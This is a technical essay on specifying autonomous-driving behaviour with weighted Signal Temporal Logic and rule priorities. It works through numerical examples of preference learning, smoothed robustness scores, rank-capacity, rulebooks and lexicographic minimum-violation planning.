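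The weights must be strictly positive. A weight of zero on a pedestrian clause would raise a collision's score from −2 to 0, which a lawful drive can also score. A tiny positive weight still ranks the lawful drive higher, but the two scores are almost equal. With a weight of 0.01, a drive that comes 1 metre too close scores −0.01, and one with a metre to spare scores 0.01 if the same clause determines both scores. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the unlawful drive a 49.5 percent chance of being chosen.

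A score of zero also stays zero under any choice of weights. The weights therefore always rank drives with positive scores first, drives tied at zero next, and drives with negative scores last. For example, five lawful drives with positive scores and three violating drives can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways, but the weights can produce at most 5! × 3! = 720 of these rankings. Without the Boolean signal for a full stop, all lawful stops would score zero and be tied.

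The proof also protects any mistake in the formula, such as the reversed inequality in the printed stop-sign rule.

### What a large weight means

The sign argument does not determine how two unlawful drives rank against each other, and weights learned from lawful drives can shift that ranking toward the worse drive. In the earlier example, with a minimum distance of 2 metres and a maximum jerk of 30, a drive with a collision (C) outranked one that braked too abruptly (D). We can add two lawful drives (A and B) to that example.

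| Drive | Distance margin | Jerk margin | No weights | Weights 1 and 9 | Mehdipour and colleagues, importance 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays 5 m away, brakes sharply | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B: stays 4 m away, brakes gently | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C: touches the pedestrian, brakes gently | −2 | 20 | −2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| D: stays 3 m away, jerk reaches 40 | 1 | −10 | −10 | −90 | −1 |

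If a passenger prefers A to B because A leaves the pedestrian more room, the weights reproduce that preference only when the weight on jerk is more than twice the weight on distance. A passenger who cares about distance therefore ends up with the smaller weight on it. This happens because the smallest product sets the score of an "and", and a large weight on a satisfied clause makes its product too large to be the smallest. If the clause is violated, though, a large weight makes the violation count for more. With a weight of 1 on distance and 9 on jerk, the jerky drive D therefore scores −90, far below the collision at −2.

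Karagulle and colleagues (2025) present the learned weights as interpretable, with each weight measuring the relative importance of its clause or time step. This interpretation needs care because, for lawful drives under an "and" or an "always", the clauses that matter most to the person tend to have small weights.

Mehdipour and colleagues avoid the reversal in their weighted version of robustness. They scale the weights of an "and" to add up to 1, then multiply a satisfied part by 1 − w and a violated part by w, so a large w means "important" in both cases. The last column of the table uses this weighting. A still ranks above B, as the passenger prefers, and the collision now ranks below the jerky drive. But the two rules still trade off against each other. If the jerk in drive D reached 50, the drive would score −2 and fall below the collision again. Only a strict priority between the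 two rules would prevent that.

### When smoothing breaks the guarantee

The minimum and maximum have sharp corners, and methods that search by following slopes work poorly with them. Programmers often substitute smooth formulas, and *STLCG++* (2025), which presents software for such computations, names two typical ones. The log-sum-exp replaces the maximum of the values a₁, …, a_m by

(1/k) × log(exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·a_m)),

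where a larger k gives a closer fit. The softmax replaces it by an average that gives larger values more weight.

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) shows that the log-sum-exp is never below the true maximum and can exceed it by up to log(m)/k. This excess can make a violation look like a success. For example, the stop rule with a small tolerance is "eventually 0.1 − v ≥ 0". A car that moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second for 60 time steps violates this rule, with a true score of −0.4. With k = 10, its smooth score is −0.4 + log(60)/10 ≈ 0.009, so the car is counted as having stopped.

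In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot and a robot arm working beside a person. In both cases, the log-sum-exp score was positive on a trajectory that violated the specification. When they had an optimizer plan the wheeled robot's path and required this score to stay high enough, it returned a violating path. They trace the worst errors to the "until" operator. If a car edges over a crosswalk line too early, the low value at that moment caps the score of every later step. Many values are then equal, which is when the log-sum-exp overshoots most.

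Other smooth scores never exceed the exact one. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) combines smooth underestimates of the minimum and maximum, and proves that a positive score implies that the formula is satisfied. Damera and colleagues construct another such score, with an error bound that does not grow with the number of time steps. With any of these scores, the programmer must first move every "not" down to the predicates because, as *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) points out, negating an underestimate produces an overestimate.

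An underestimate is good enough for a controller, which only has to ensure that the drive it accepts is lawful, but using one to rank drives can place an unlawful drive above a lawful one. Suppose a lawful drive has a margin of 0.1 at each of 60 steps. With k = 10, its smooth minimum is 0.1 − 0.41 = −0.31. A drive that breaks the rule by 0.2 at a single step, with ample margins elsewhere, scores about −0.2 and ranks higher. A safe ranking requires a score that is positive for lawful drives and negative for unlawful ones. The exact minimum and maximum always meet this requirement, and some scores based on averages do so by treating positive and negative values differently.

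In practice, it is best to use smoothing only while searching for weights, if at all, and to rank drives with the exact formula afterwards. Karagulle and colleagues (2023) smoothed the score in one of their two search methods. They set their equivalent of k to 10¹⁰, which makes the approximation practically exact, and they warn that lowering it to help the search converge may compromise soundness.

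### A test with unlawful drives

Karagulle and colleagues tested how ordinary preference learners rank unlawful drives, using one participant's answers in the stop-sign scenario. They simulated a hundred drives that violated the rule and paired each with a lawful one. A method passed a pair if it ranked the lawful drive higher.

"Learning Driving Preferences Under Signal Temporal Logic Rules" compares the weighted formula with two baselines. Both use the same numerical features, which describe the frequencies in a drive's signals and include its unweighted robustness. A Bradley–Terry model scores each drive from these features, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses them to predict which drive of a pair the person would choose.

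Each method was trained once on the participant's fifty choices between lawful drives, and once on those choices plus fifty mixed pairs, each with one lawful and one violating drive. After the second training, it was tested on the remaining fifty mixed pairs.

| Method | Lawful drive preferred, trained on lawful pairs only | Lawful drive preferred, violating examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 100% | 100% |
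| Bradley–Terry on features | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

Both baselines did worse than chance when trained only on lawful pairs. One possible explanation is that a learner trained on the choices of someone who likes gentle changes of speed will favour them, and a car that never stops can have the gentlest speed curve. The baselines could have used the sign of the robustness feature to recognize violations, but using it does not improve a learner's fit to lawful training data.

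The three figures of 100 percent do not mean the same thing. The weighted formula would reach 100 percent even with random weights, because the sign proof guarantees the result for every such pair, so the test could not have exposed a mistake in the formula. The support vector machine reached 100 percent by learning from examples, and its accuracy may not hold for violations unlike those in the simulator. The exact percentages for the baselines mean little with one participant and one scenario, but they are enough to show that the baselines do fail.

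The comparison omits an obvious alternative: an engineer could check each drive against the plain formula, discard those that violate it and let any learner rank the rest. That system would also score 100 percent. Karagulle and colleagues also favor the weighted formula because it can be used directly in controller synthesis, whereas they consider it unclear how to use a generic preference model there.

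### Preferences that no weights can express

By design, safety restricts how lawful drives can rank against unlawful ones. The formula also restricts how lawful drives can rank against each other, which may be unintended.

Suppose a rule is written so that "not" applies only to individual predicates, and each negated predicate is treated as a predicate itself. If drive P then has at least as large a margin as drive Q on every predicate at every step, P scores at least as high as Q under all weights, because minimum, maximum and multiplication by a positive number all preserve order. Mehdipour and colleagues list this property, called monotonicity, for their own version of weighted Signal Temporal Logic.

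For example, two cars stop at the same moment, one 2 metres before a stop sign and the other half a metre before it. If the distance x_stop − x is the only numerical margin in the rule, no choice of weights can rank the closer stop higher. A passenger who likes to stop near the line for a better view of cross traffic therefore can't teach the car to do so.

The repaired rule also requires the stop to be within 3 metres of the sign. This extra clause, 3 − (x_stop − x) ≥ 0, has a larger margin for the closer stop, so the two cars now have margins of (2, 1) and (0.5, 2.5). With equal weights they score 1 and 0.5, but weights of 10 and 1 reverse the ranking, with scores of 1 and 2.5. The clause was added to exclude a stop 40 metres back, but it also lets the learner represent a preference for stopping close to the sign. A speed limit on its own has the same defect as the original distance clause,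 since it can only favour the slower of two otherwise identical drives.

### Rank-realizability and rank-capacity

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) formalize this concern with two definitions in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. A formula is *rank-realizable* over a set of drives if, for every ranking of the set without ties, some choice of weights produces that ranking. The *rank-capacity* of a formula is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. Rank-capacity resembles the VC-dimension in learning theory, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

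The paper's example uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four signals, each one step long. We can think of x as how much room the car leaves and y as how smoothly it drives.

| Signal | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

The score is the smaller of w₁x and w₂y, so the ranking depends only on the ratio w₂/w₁. The rankings below cover all values of the ratio and list the best signal first.

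| w₂/w₁ | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

That makes 6 of the 24 possible rankings. The paper lists 7, but its list contains an error. For example, it includes 3, 2, 1, 4, which would need a ratio both below 1, to put signal 3 above signal 2, and above 1, to put signal 1 above signal 4. With either count, signal 1 or signal 4 always comes last, so the formula cannot represent somebody who likes both extremes and dislikes the compromises between them.

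Joining the formula to itself with "or" removes the restriction. "φ or φ" has the same legal meaning as φ, but each copy has its own weights, and the score becomes the larger of two minimums. For example, one copy could have weights of 6.4 on x and 0.25 on y, and the other 0.3 on x and 7.2 on y.

| Signal | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
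| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The ranking is 1, 4, 2, 3, which puts both extremes first. Each signal's score depends on a different one of the four weights, so one can set each score independently to any value between 1/4 and 1, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining the formula to itself by "and" does not help here, because a minimum of two minimums is another minimum over x and y.

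### Base weights and critical paths

To decide whether a larger formula has this freedom, Karagulle and colleagues give each predicate at each time step a *base weight*. This is the product of all weights along the path through the formula to that predicate at that step. In the example that scored 6, the base weights at step 2 are 3 × 1 = 3 for the predicate −s₁ ≥ 0 and 3 × 2 = 6 for s₂ ≥ 0.

The *critical path* of a drive leads to the predicate and time step that set its score. This example has more than one critical path, because 3 × 2 and 6 × 1 both equal 6. A small adjustment to either weight might then change which predicate sets the score.

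The test looks for weights that meet three conditions:

- Every drive in the set scores exactly 1.
- Each drive has a single critical path.
- No two drives share a critical path.

If such weights exist, adjusting a drive's own base weight can slightly raise or lower its score without affecting the others. Starting from a tie, these small adjustments can produce any ranking. Karagulle and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They take logarithms to turn the products of weights into sums, which keeps the constraints linear.

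Base weights cannot always vary independently. In "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", the "and" uses one pair of weights for all time steps, so the ratio between the base weights of x and y cannot change to make x decisive early in the drive and y decisive later. "(Always x ≥ 0) and (always y ≥ 0)" allows the same behavior, but each "always" has its own step weights, so the ratio can change over time. The comfort clause from the 2024 paper, □(a ≤ 10 ∧ j ≤ 30), keeps the ratio between the acceleration and jerk weights the same at every step. Splitting it into two clauses would let the learner vary that ratio over time without changing what the rule allows.

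Using Boolean signals also limits how many drives the test can certify. Each drive needs its own pair of predicate and time step, so the test can certify at most as many drives as the formula has such pairs. Pairs with a Boolean signal don't help, because a value of +∞ or −∞ can't set a finite score.

### Results for a robot and for repeated formulas

Karagulle and colleagues applied the test to a simulated robot. The robot had to visit region A or region B within ten seconds, then reach region C within the next ten and stay there, while avoiding an unsafe area and remaining inside the boundary. For twelve trajectories that satisfied this task, the MILP had no solution.

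This result is inconclusive because the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The formula may be unable to produce some ranking, or it may be able to produce all of them in a way the test does not detect. Settling the question would require searching for weights separately for each of the 479,001,600 possible rankings of twelve trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues find it plausible that the formula cannot produce some ranking, since several of the trajectories were nearly identical.

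The rank-capacity of the same formula is at least 45, the largest number for which the solver returned an answer within an hour. The solver could choose both the weights and the signals, and the signals did not have to obey the robot's dynamics. So the formula allows many different rankings in principle, but a real robot may never produce 45 trajectories that differ in the ways those rankings require.

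Matching a person's answers to a questionnaire is easier than matching a full ranking. Ten trajectories can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but if they are shown in five separate pairs, a person can answer in only 32 ways. In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues tried three of these patterns on essentially the same robot task: the original answers, the same answers with one flipped, and the same answers with all five flipped. The learned weights led to visibly different trajectories each time. This shows that changing the preferences can change the result, but not that the formula could match all 32 patterns.

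Repeating a formula can raise its capacity, but not predictably. Here θ stands for "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" at a single step. The 2026 paper gives these values, found with a time limit of one hour per problem.

| Formula | Copies of θ | Rank-capacity found |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 2 |
| θ or θ | 2 | 2 |
| θ and θ | 2 | 4 |
| (θ or θ) and (θ or θ) | 4 | 4 |
| (θ and θ) and (θ and θ) | 4 | 8 |
| the fourth formula joined to itself by "or" | 8 | 6 |

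Eight copies reach a lower value than four copies arranged better. The method gives lower bounds, so the true capacity of the last formula could be higher. Karagulle and colleagues do not yet know which structural features determine the capacity, and an engineer who changes a formula has to run the test again.

### Using the test before collecting answers

The 2026 paper does not test the driving formulas, but the method applies to them directly, and its best use is before anybody answers a question. Once the engineer has a formula and a set of candidate drives, the check could go as follows:

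1. Compute the plain score of every drive. Remove the violating ones, and repair the formula if lawful drives score zero.
2. Run the test on the two drives of each planned question. If it succeeds, some weights can reproduce either answer.
3. Where it fails, look for a drive with larger margins throughout. In that case one of the two answers can never fit, and the question tells the learner little.
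4. Replace such pairs with drives that differ in more than one respect, or change the formula by adding an opposing clause, splitting an "always" or repeating a part. Confirm that the new version still accepts and rejects the same drives.
5. Run the test on larger groups of drives, as far as computing time allows.

In the 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues selected pairs whose signals were far enough apart for people to see the difference. But the formula may still be unable to rank such a pair both ways, whatever the weights. If this isn't checked and the weights fail to reproduce a person's answer, either the person was inconsistent or the formula was too inflexible, and it may not be possible to tell which from the data alone.

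One set of weights can match all the answers together if the whole set of drives passes the test, not just each pair, and the answers contain no cycle such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a formula this flexible fits arbitrary answers as well as sincere ones, so a perfect match on those drives is no evidence that the weights describe the person. The researcher has to test the weights on answers not used in the fitting.

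## Setting priorities when rules conflict

Sometimes every drive available to a car breaks a rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that met a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road in front of it. The car swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic, because it could not both keep its lane and avoid the rider. The weighted formula's guarantee does not determine which rule to break in such a case, because it only ranks lawful drives above unlawful ones.

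Engineers express priority between rules in two ways. A weight makes one rule count for more, but a large enough difference on another rule can still outweigh it. Under a strict order, a lower rule counts only when two drives tie on every higher rule. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

### Why a weight is not a priority

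This example joins two rules with "and", one about the distance to a pedestrian and one about speed. The table gives the margins of four invented drives, in metres and metres per second, and their scores under two choices of weights.

| Drive | Pedestrian margin | Speed margin | Equal weights | Weight of 10 on pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
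| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Drive 1 comes half a metre too close to the pedestrian, and drive 2 exceeds the speed limit by 3 metres per second. With equal weights, drive 1 ranks higher. A weight of 10 on the pedestrian margin reverses that ranking, but it also affects drives 3 and 4, which are both lawful. Their weighted pedestrian margins are 5 and 20, both larger than their speed margin of 1, so the two drives tie with a score of 1, although drive 4 leaves the pedestrian 1.5 metres more room.

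No weight in between solves the problem, because drive 2 outranks drive 1 only when the weight is above 6, and drives 3 and 4 tie as soon as it reaches 2. Even with a weight of 10, drive 2 would score −6 and fall below drive 1 again if it exceeded the limit by 6 metres per second.

Mehdipour and colleagues' weighting, with an importance of 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for speed, ranks all four drives sensibly. But it still trades one rule against the other, so drive 2 would again rank below drive 1 if it exceeded the speed limit by 5 metres per second.

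The Boolean signal for full stops creates a strict but undesirable priority. A car that fails to stop scores −∞ whatever else it does. Under the 2024 intersection formula, a car that stops properly and later touches the pedestrian scores −2 if its other margins are positive. Whatever the weights, the formula therefore ranks this car above one that makes a rolling stop but stays ten metres away from everybody.

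A strict order with the pedestrian rule first handles all four drives. It compares violations, which are zero for a satisfied rule and otherwise the size of the negative margin. Drive 1 has violations of (0.5, 0) and drive 2 has (0, 3), so drive 2 ranks higher, no matter how fast it goes. Drives 3 and 4 both have (0, 0), so they tie and the passenger's preferences decide between them. Comparing margins instead of violations would not work, because a car that stayed 50 metres from a pedestrian would always rank above one that stayed 40 metres away, and lower rules would almost never matter.

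### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks, the most widely used framework for such priorities. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. No outcome is ruled out entirely, so when all of them are bad, the car should take the least bad one.

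This makes the measure of violation important. A speed rule that scores compliance as 0 and any excess as 1 gives the car no reason to slow down once it is over the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

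Under a rulebook, drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less than y does. If neither drive is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves them unranked.

Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the lane and four possible drives. Drive a ends up blocked behind the obstacle, and b squeezes past it within the lane. Drives c and d cross the lane boundary and keep their distance from the obstacle, with d taking the longer path. The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, unranked relative to each other. Drive a is the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter, but b is not comparable with c or d. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best drive, and the reverse ranking makes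 c the best. Censi and colleagues consider it useful to leave some rules unranked, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers.

A planner has to choose one drive, so Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, sort the rules into classes of equal priority and put the classes in a strict order, so that the priorities of any two rules can be compared. The better drive is the one whose most important violated rule belongs to a lower-priority class. If the most important rules violated by both drives are in the same class, the drive with the smaller maximum violation in that class is better. If those maximums are equal, the drives tie, even if one is worse on lower-priority rules.

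These definitions can rank the same two drives differently. Suppose pedestrian clearance has the highest priority and comfort the lowest, and violations range from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Drive P | Drive Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian clearance | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.3 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0.4 |
| Comfort | 0.5 | 0 |

If lane keeping and the speed limit are unranked, a rulebook does not rank P and Q. If the two rules form one class, P ranks higher under Xiao and colleagues' definition, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. In a lexicographic order with lane keeping above the speed limit, Q ranks higher. Treating rules as equal requires comparing their violation scores, so differing units are again a problem within each class. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling every violation to lie between 0 and 1, but the choice of scale affects the result.

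### Solving one level at a time

Minimum-violation planning means finding the trajectory that breaks the rules least, given their priorities. The most direct method solves a separate problem for each rule, starting with the highest priority. It finds the smallest achievable violation of the top rule, then minimizes the violation of the next rule while holding the first at that value, and continues down the list. Each problem therefore has one more constraint than the one before it.

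Xiao and colleagues' planner first looks for a drive that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it allows violations in the lowest-priority class, then in the next class up, and so on through all combinations of classes. Three classes give eight combinations, each requiring a small optimization at every time step of the drive, which usually takes less than 0.01 seconds. Once the planner allows violations in several classes, however, it minimizes a weighted sum of them, so the weights again determine how much each rule is violated.

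One of their test scenarios shows that a correctly applied priority order can still produce the wrong drive. A parked car blocks part of the lane, and a pedestrian has just got out of it. Allowing violations of only the lowest rule, a minimum speed, already gives a solution: the car stops behind the parked vehicle and stays there. This is the best drive under the stated order, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might be undesirable, so they also allowed violations of the lane-keeping and comfort rules. The car then left its lane slightly and drove past, with a violation of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. A strict order does not allow a small violation of a higher rule to avoid a long wait.

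### When a single score can reproduce the order

Planning is faster when a single score represents the whole priority order, because the planner solves only one problem. Such a score is easy to build if each rule is either kept or broken. With three rules in strict order, weights of 4, 2 and 1 make breaking the top rule worse than breaking both others. Chang and colleagues use weights of this kind to measure how badly a drive fails a rulebook.

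Enforcing a strict priority order with weights becomes harder when the size of a violation matters. A speed violation of 5 with a weight of 2 outweighs a pedestrian violation of 1 with a weight of 4, and a larger pedestrian weight only raises the speed violation needed for this to happen. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that suitable weights exist only under special assumptions, such as linear or convex problems. In general, no single score of any kind can represent a strict priority order over continuous violations. Each size of the top violation would need its own interval of scores, with room for every size of the next violation, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are far fewer fractions than real numbers, so there cannot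 be an interval for every size of the top violation.

Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each violation to one of a few levels. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3. The score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, and lower is better.

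| Drive | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower rules can add at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27 points, so they can never outweigh a collision. Halder and colleagues prove that the score exactly reproduces the strict order of the rounded violations.

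But rounding can reverse the original order. The third drive in the table made more progress than the second, so comparing the exact violations would rank it higher. Rounding puts both at progress level 1, so the second drive wins on lane keeping. Halder and colleagues partly intend this, because without rounding, a top-rule violation of 3.005 beats one of 3.006 even if the lower rule is violated by 100 in the first case and by 2 in the second. The engineer who sets the levels therefore also decides which differences on a higher rule are small enough to ignore.

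They tested the method with 12 STL rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Planning took 0.38 seconds on average. The same solver, working one level at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no feasible plan in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two approaches' plans were almost equally good. The failures stem as much from the solver as from solving by levels, because this solver samples drives at random and discards those that don't match the fixed values exactly. Even the faster method took longer than the simulated car's 0.2-second time step, so it would have to be faster to replan at every step.

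Plain robustness scores a drive only by its worst moment, so a car that returns quickly to its lane can get the same score as one that stays out. Halder and colleagues therefore add the duration of a violation to its size. With this measure, a car that had moved aside for an ambulance returned promptly to its lane.

### Rewards that preserve rank

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, build a score without rounding, by applying the strict order only to which rules a drive satisfies. For N rules in order of priority, with robustness values ρ₁ to ρ_N, the reward is

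R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N), summed over i from 1 to N.

The step function is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it does not. The constant a must be greater than 2, and each robustness value must lie between −a/2 and a/2.

With three rules and a = 2.01, the bonuses for satisfying them are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The top bonus exceeds the sum of the other two by about 2.07. The rest of the reward is the average robustness, which can differ by at most 2.01 between two drives, too little to offset this difference. The same argument holds for any number of rules, so a drive with a better pattern of satisfied rules always gets a higher reward.

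Veer and colleagues use tanh to compress the robustness values into the permitted range. With a scaling constant of 1, the four drives from the start of this section receive rewards of about 2.16, 3.92, 6.66 and 6.91. Drive 2 now scores higher than drive 1, and the two lawful drives no longer tie.

However, the order does not apply to the size of a violation. Suppose two drives violate the pedestrian rule and obey the speed rule, with compressed values of (−0.2, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0.9). Their averages are −0.05 and 0, so the second drive gets the higher reward even though it comes much closer to the pedestrian.

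Veer and colleagues also replace the step with a smooth curve so that they can use a gradient-based optimizer, but the proof no longer applies near the boundary of a rule. With two rules and the steepness they chose for the curve, a drive at (−0.01, 0.9) gets a reward of about 4.17, and one at (0.01, −0.9) gets about 1.88. The first drive gets the higher reward even though it violates the pedestrian rule. As with smoothed robustness, the final choice should be made with the exact version.

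Their planner first evaluates 7,776 rough trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor, then refines the best one. In six simulated scenarios, mean planning times ranged from 0.091 to 0.105 seconds, with a maximum of 0.133 seconds. With the same rules and settings, the car changed lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle when there was a gap, used the shoulder when there was none, and stopped when it was moving slowly enough. At a stop sign, it broke the minimum-speed rule to stop for the required one second because the stop rule ranked higher. Each scenario was run only once, so these results demonstrate the method but don't measure how often it fails.

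### Tiered penalties

The fastest of these planners gives up the strict order. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack variable at every time step, which sets how far the car may break that tier's rules. The planner penalizes the square of each slack, with much larger weights for higher tiers. Collision avoidance is in the top tier, but the planner can still relax it in exchange for a penalty.

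A squared penalty lets the planner break a rule slightly when doing so helps elsewhere. Suppose that breaking a safety rule by an amount s lowers the rest of the planner's objective by 10s, for example by improving comfort, and that the penalty weight is 1,000. The planner then minimizes 1,000s² − 10s, which is lowest at s = 0.005. A larger weight makes the violation smaller but never zero. With a linear penalty, the planner would minimize 1,000s − 10s, which is lowest at s = 0. A linear penalty therefore enforces a rule exactly whenever that is possible, provided that its weight exceeds the largest reduction that a unit of violation can bring elsewhere, which changes with the traffic situation. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares because they made the solver more reliable, and state that their weights bias the planner towards the priorities without enforcing them.

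Their planner made a new plan every 100 milliseconds, with a median solving time of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. They tested it in 150 scenarios from recorded traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drives, but its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 and 2.9 points lower for two rules about staying on the road surface.

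| Method | What it preserves | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | strict order of rounded violations | 4.9 s mean, when it found a plan |
| One score from rounded violations | strict order of rounded violations | 0.38 s mean |
| Rank-preserving reward | strict order of which rules hold, before smoothing | 0.091 to 0.105 s mean |
| Tiered squared penalties | a bias towards higher tiers | 0.028 s median |

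Only the first two times come from the same rules, scenarios and computer. The others can't be compared directly, but they show that a planner can account for priorities while producing about ten plans per second.

### Whether people's choices follow an order

A strict order of rules may work well for controlling a car even if it doesn't describe how people judge driving. The best available evidence of people's judgments is the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible drives. Annotators compared the drives in pairs and chose the better one. They could disagree, for example with eight preferring the first drive and two the second. A Bradley–Terry model combines these votes into a single preference for each pair.

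Chang and colleagues compared these preferences with a rulebook whose order they had set without using the data. The rulebook ranks groups of rules, with safety-critical rules first, followed by rules for keeping to the road, making traffic safer, being predictable to others, and taking precautions.

| Model | Match with the crowd's preference |
|---|---|
| Rulebook with a preset order | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
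| An earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| A separate order for each scenario | 85.1% to 86.0% |

A typical annotator agreed with the crowd's preference about 84 percent of the time, so the preset rulebook predicts the crowd almost as well as one of its members does. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the 20 percent that the rulebook gets wrong to disagreement between people. Disagreement is only part of the explanation, because the rulebook has to predict just one combined preference for each pair. A perfect model could get every pair right, so 84 percent is not an upper limit on accuracy.

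The match also doesn't show whether people rank rules strictly or weigh all considerations together. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, which lets one consideration compensate for another, and its result is within two points of the rulebook's. The uncertainty on each figure is also about two points. Because of limits in the dataset, the comparison left out progress and passenger comfort, where a conflict between preferences and rules seems most likely. It therefore couldn't show whether people would give up a full stop for a smoother ride.

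### What tuning changes

Chang and colleagues fitted the rulebook to the crowd's preferences in two ways. The milder one adjusts the thresholds inside the rules, such as the distance that counts as sufficient clearance. It goes through the rules from highest priority to lowest, tries several values for each threshold, and keeps the one that best matches the preferences. On pairs held back from the tuning, this raised agreement with those preferences from 80.9 to 81.8 percent.

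Tuning thresholds doesn't change the order of the rules, but it can change which rule decides the preferred drive. If the required clearance grows from 1 metre to 2, more drives violate the clearance rule, and it overrides the rules below it more often. If a passenger's or a crowd's preference for smaller gaps reduces the required clearance, it in effect weakens a safety rule without changing its rank. Changing a rule's definition can also change the result. Requiring only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed the preferred drive in 69 pairs and reduced the match by about two points.

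The second method changes the order itself. It keeps the safety-critical group at the top and repeatedly swaps two of the other groups whenever the swap improves the match. When applied to each scenario separately, the method gives the 85 to 86 percent in the table. The four groups to arrange can be put in 24 orders per scenario, and Chang and colleagues report no separate test data for this step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting chance differences in the votes.

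In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the preset order favours a swerve that increases the clearance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had approached it. The tuned order fits their votes by placing predictability above clearance, but it would also apply when the car is the one that comes too close. It would be better to change the clearance rule so that it counts only violations the car causes. Chang and colleagues suggest that such a distinction could prevent these errors.

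### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, based on an informed public debate, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. Engineers should not make these choices, but manufacturers may decide the rest. The only priority they regard as beyond discussion is that human safety comes first. The task is large but manageable. nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules, and they estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

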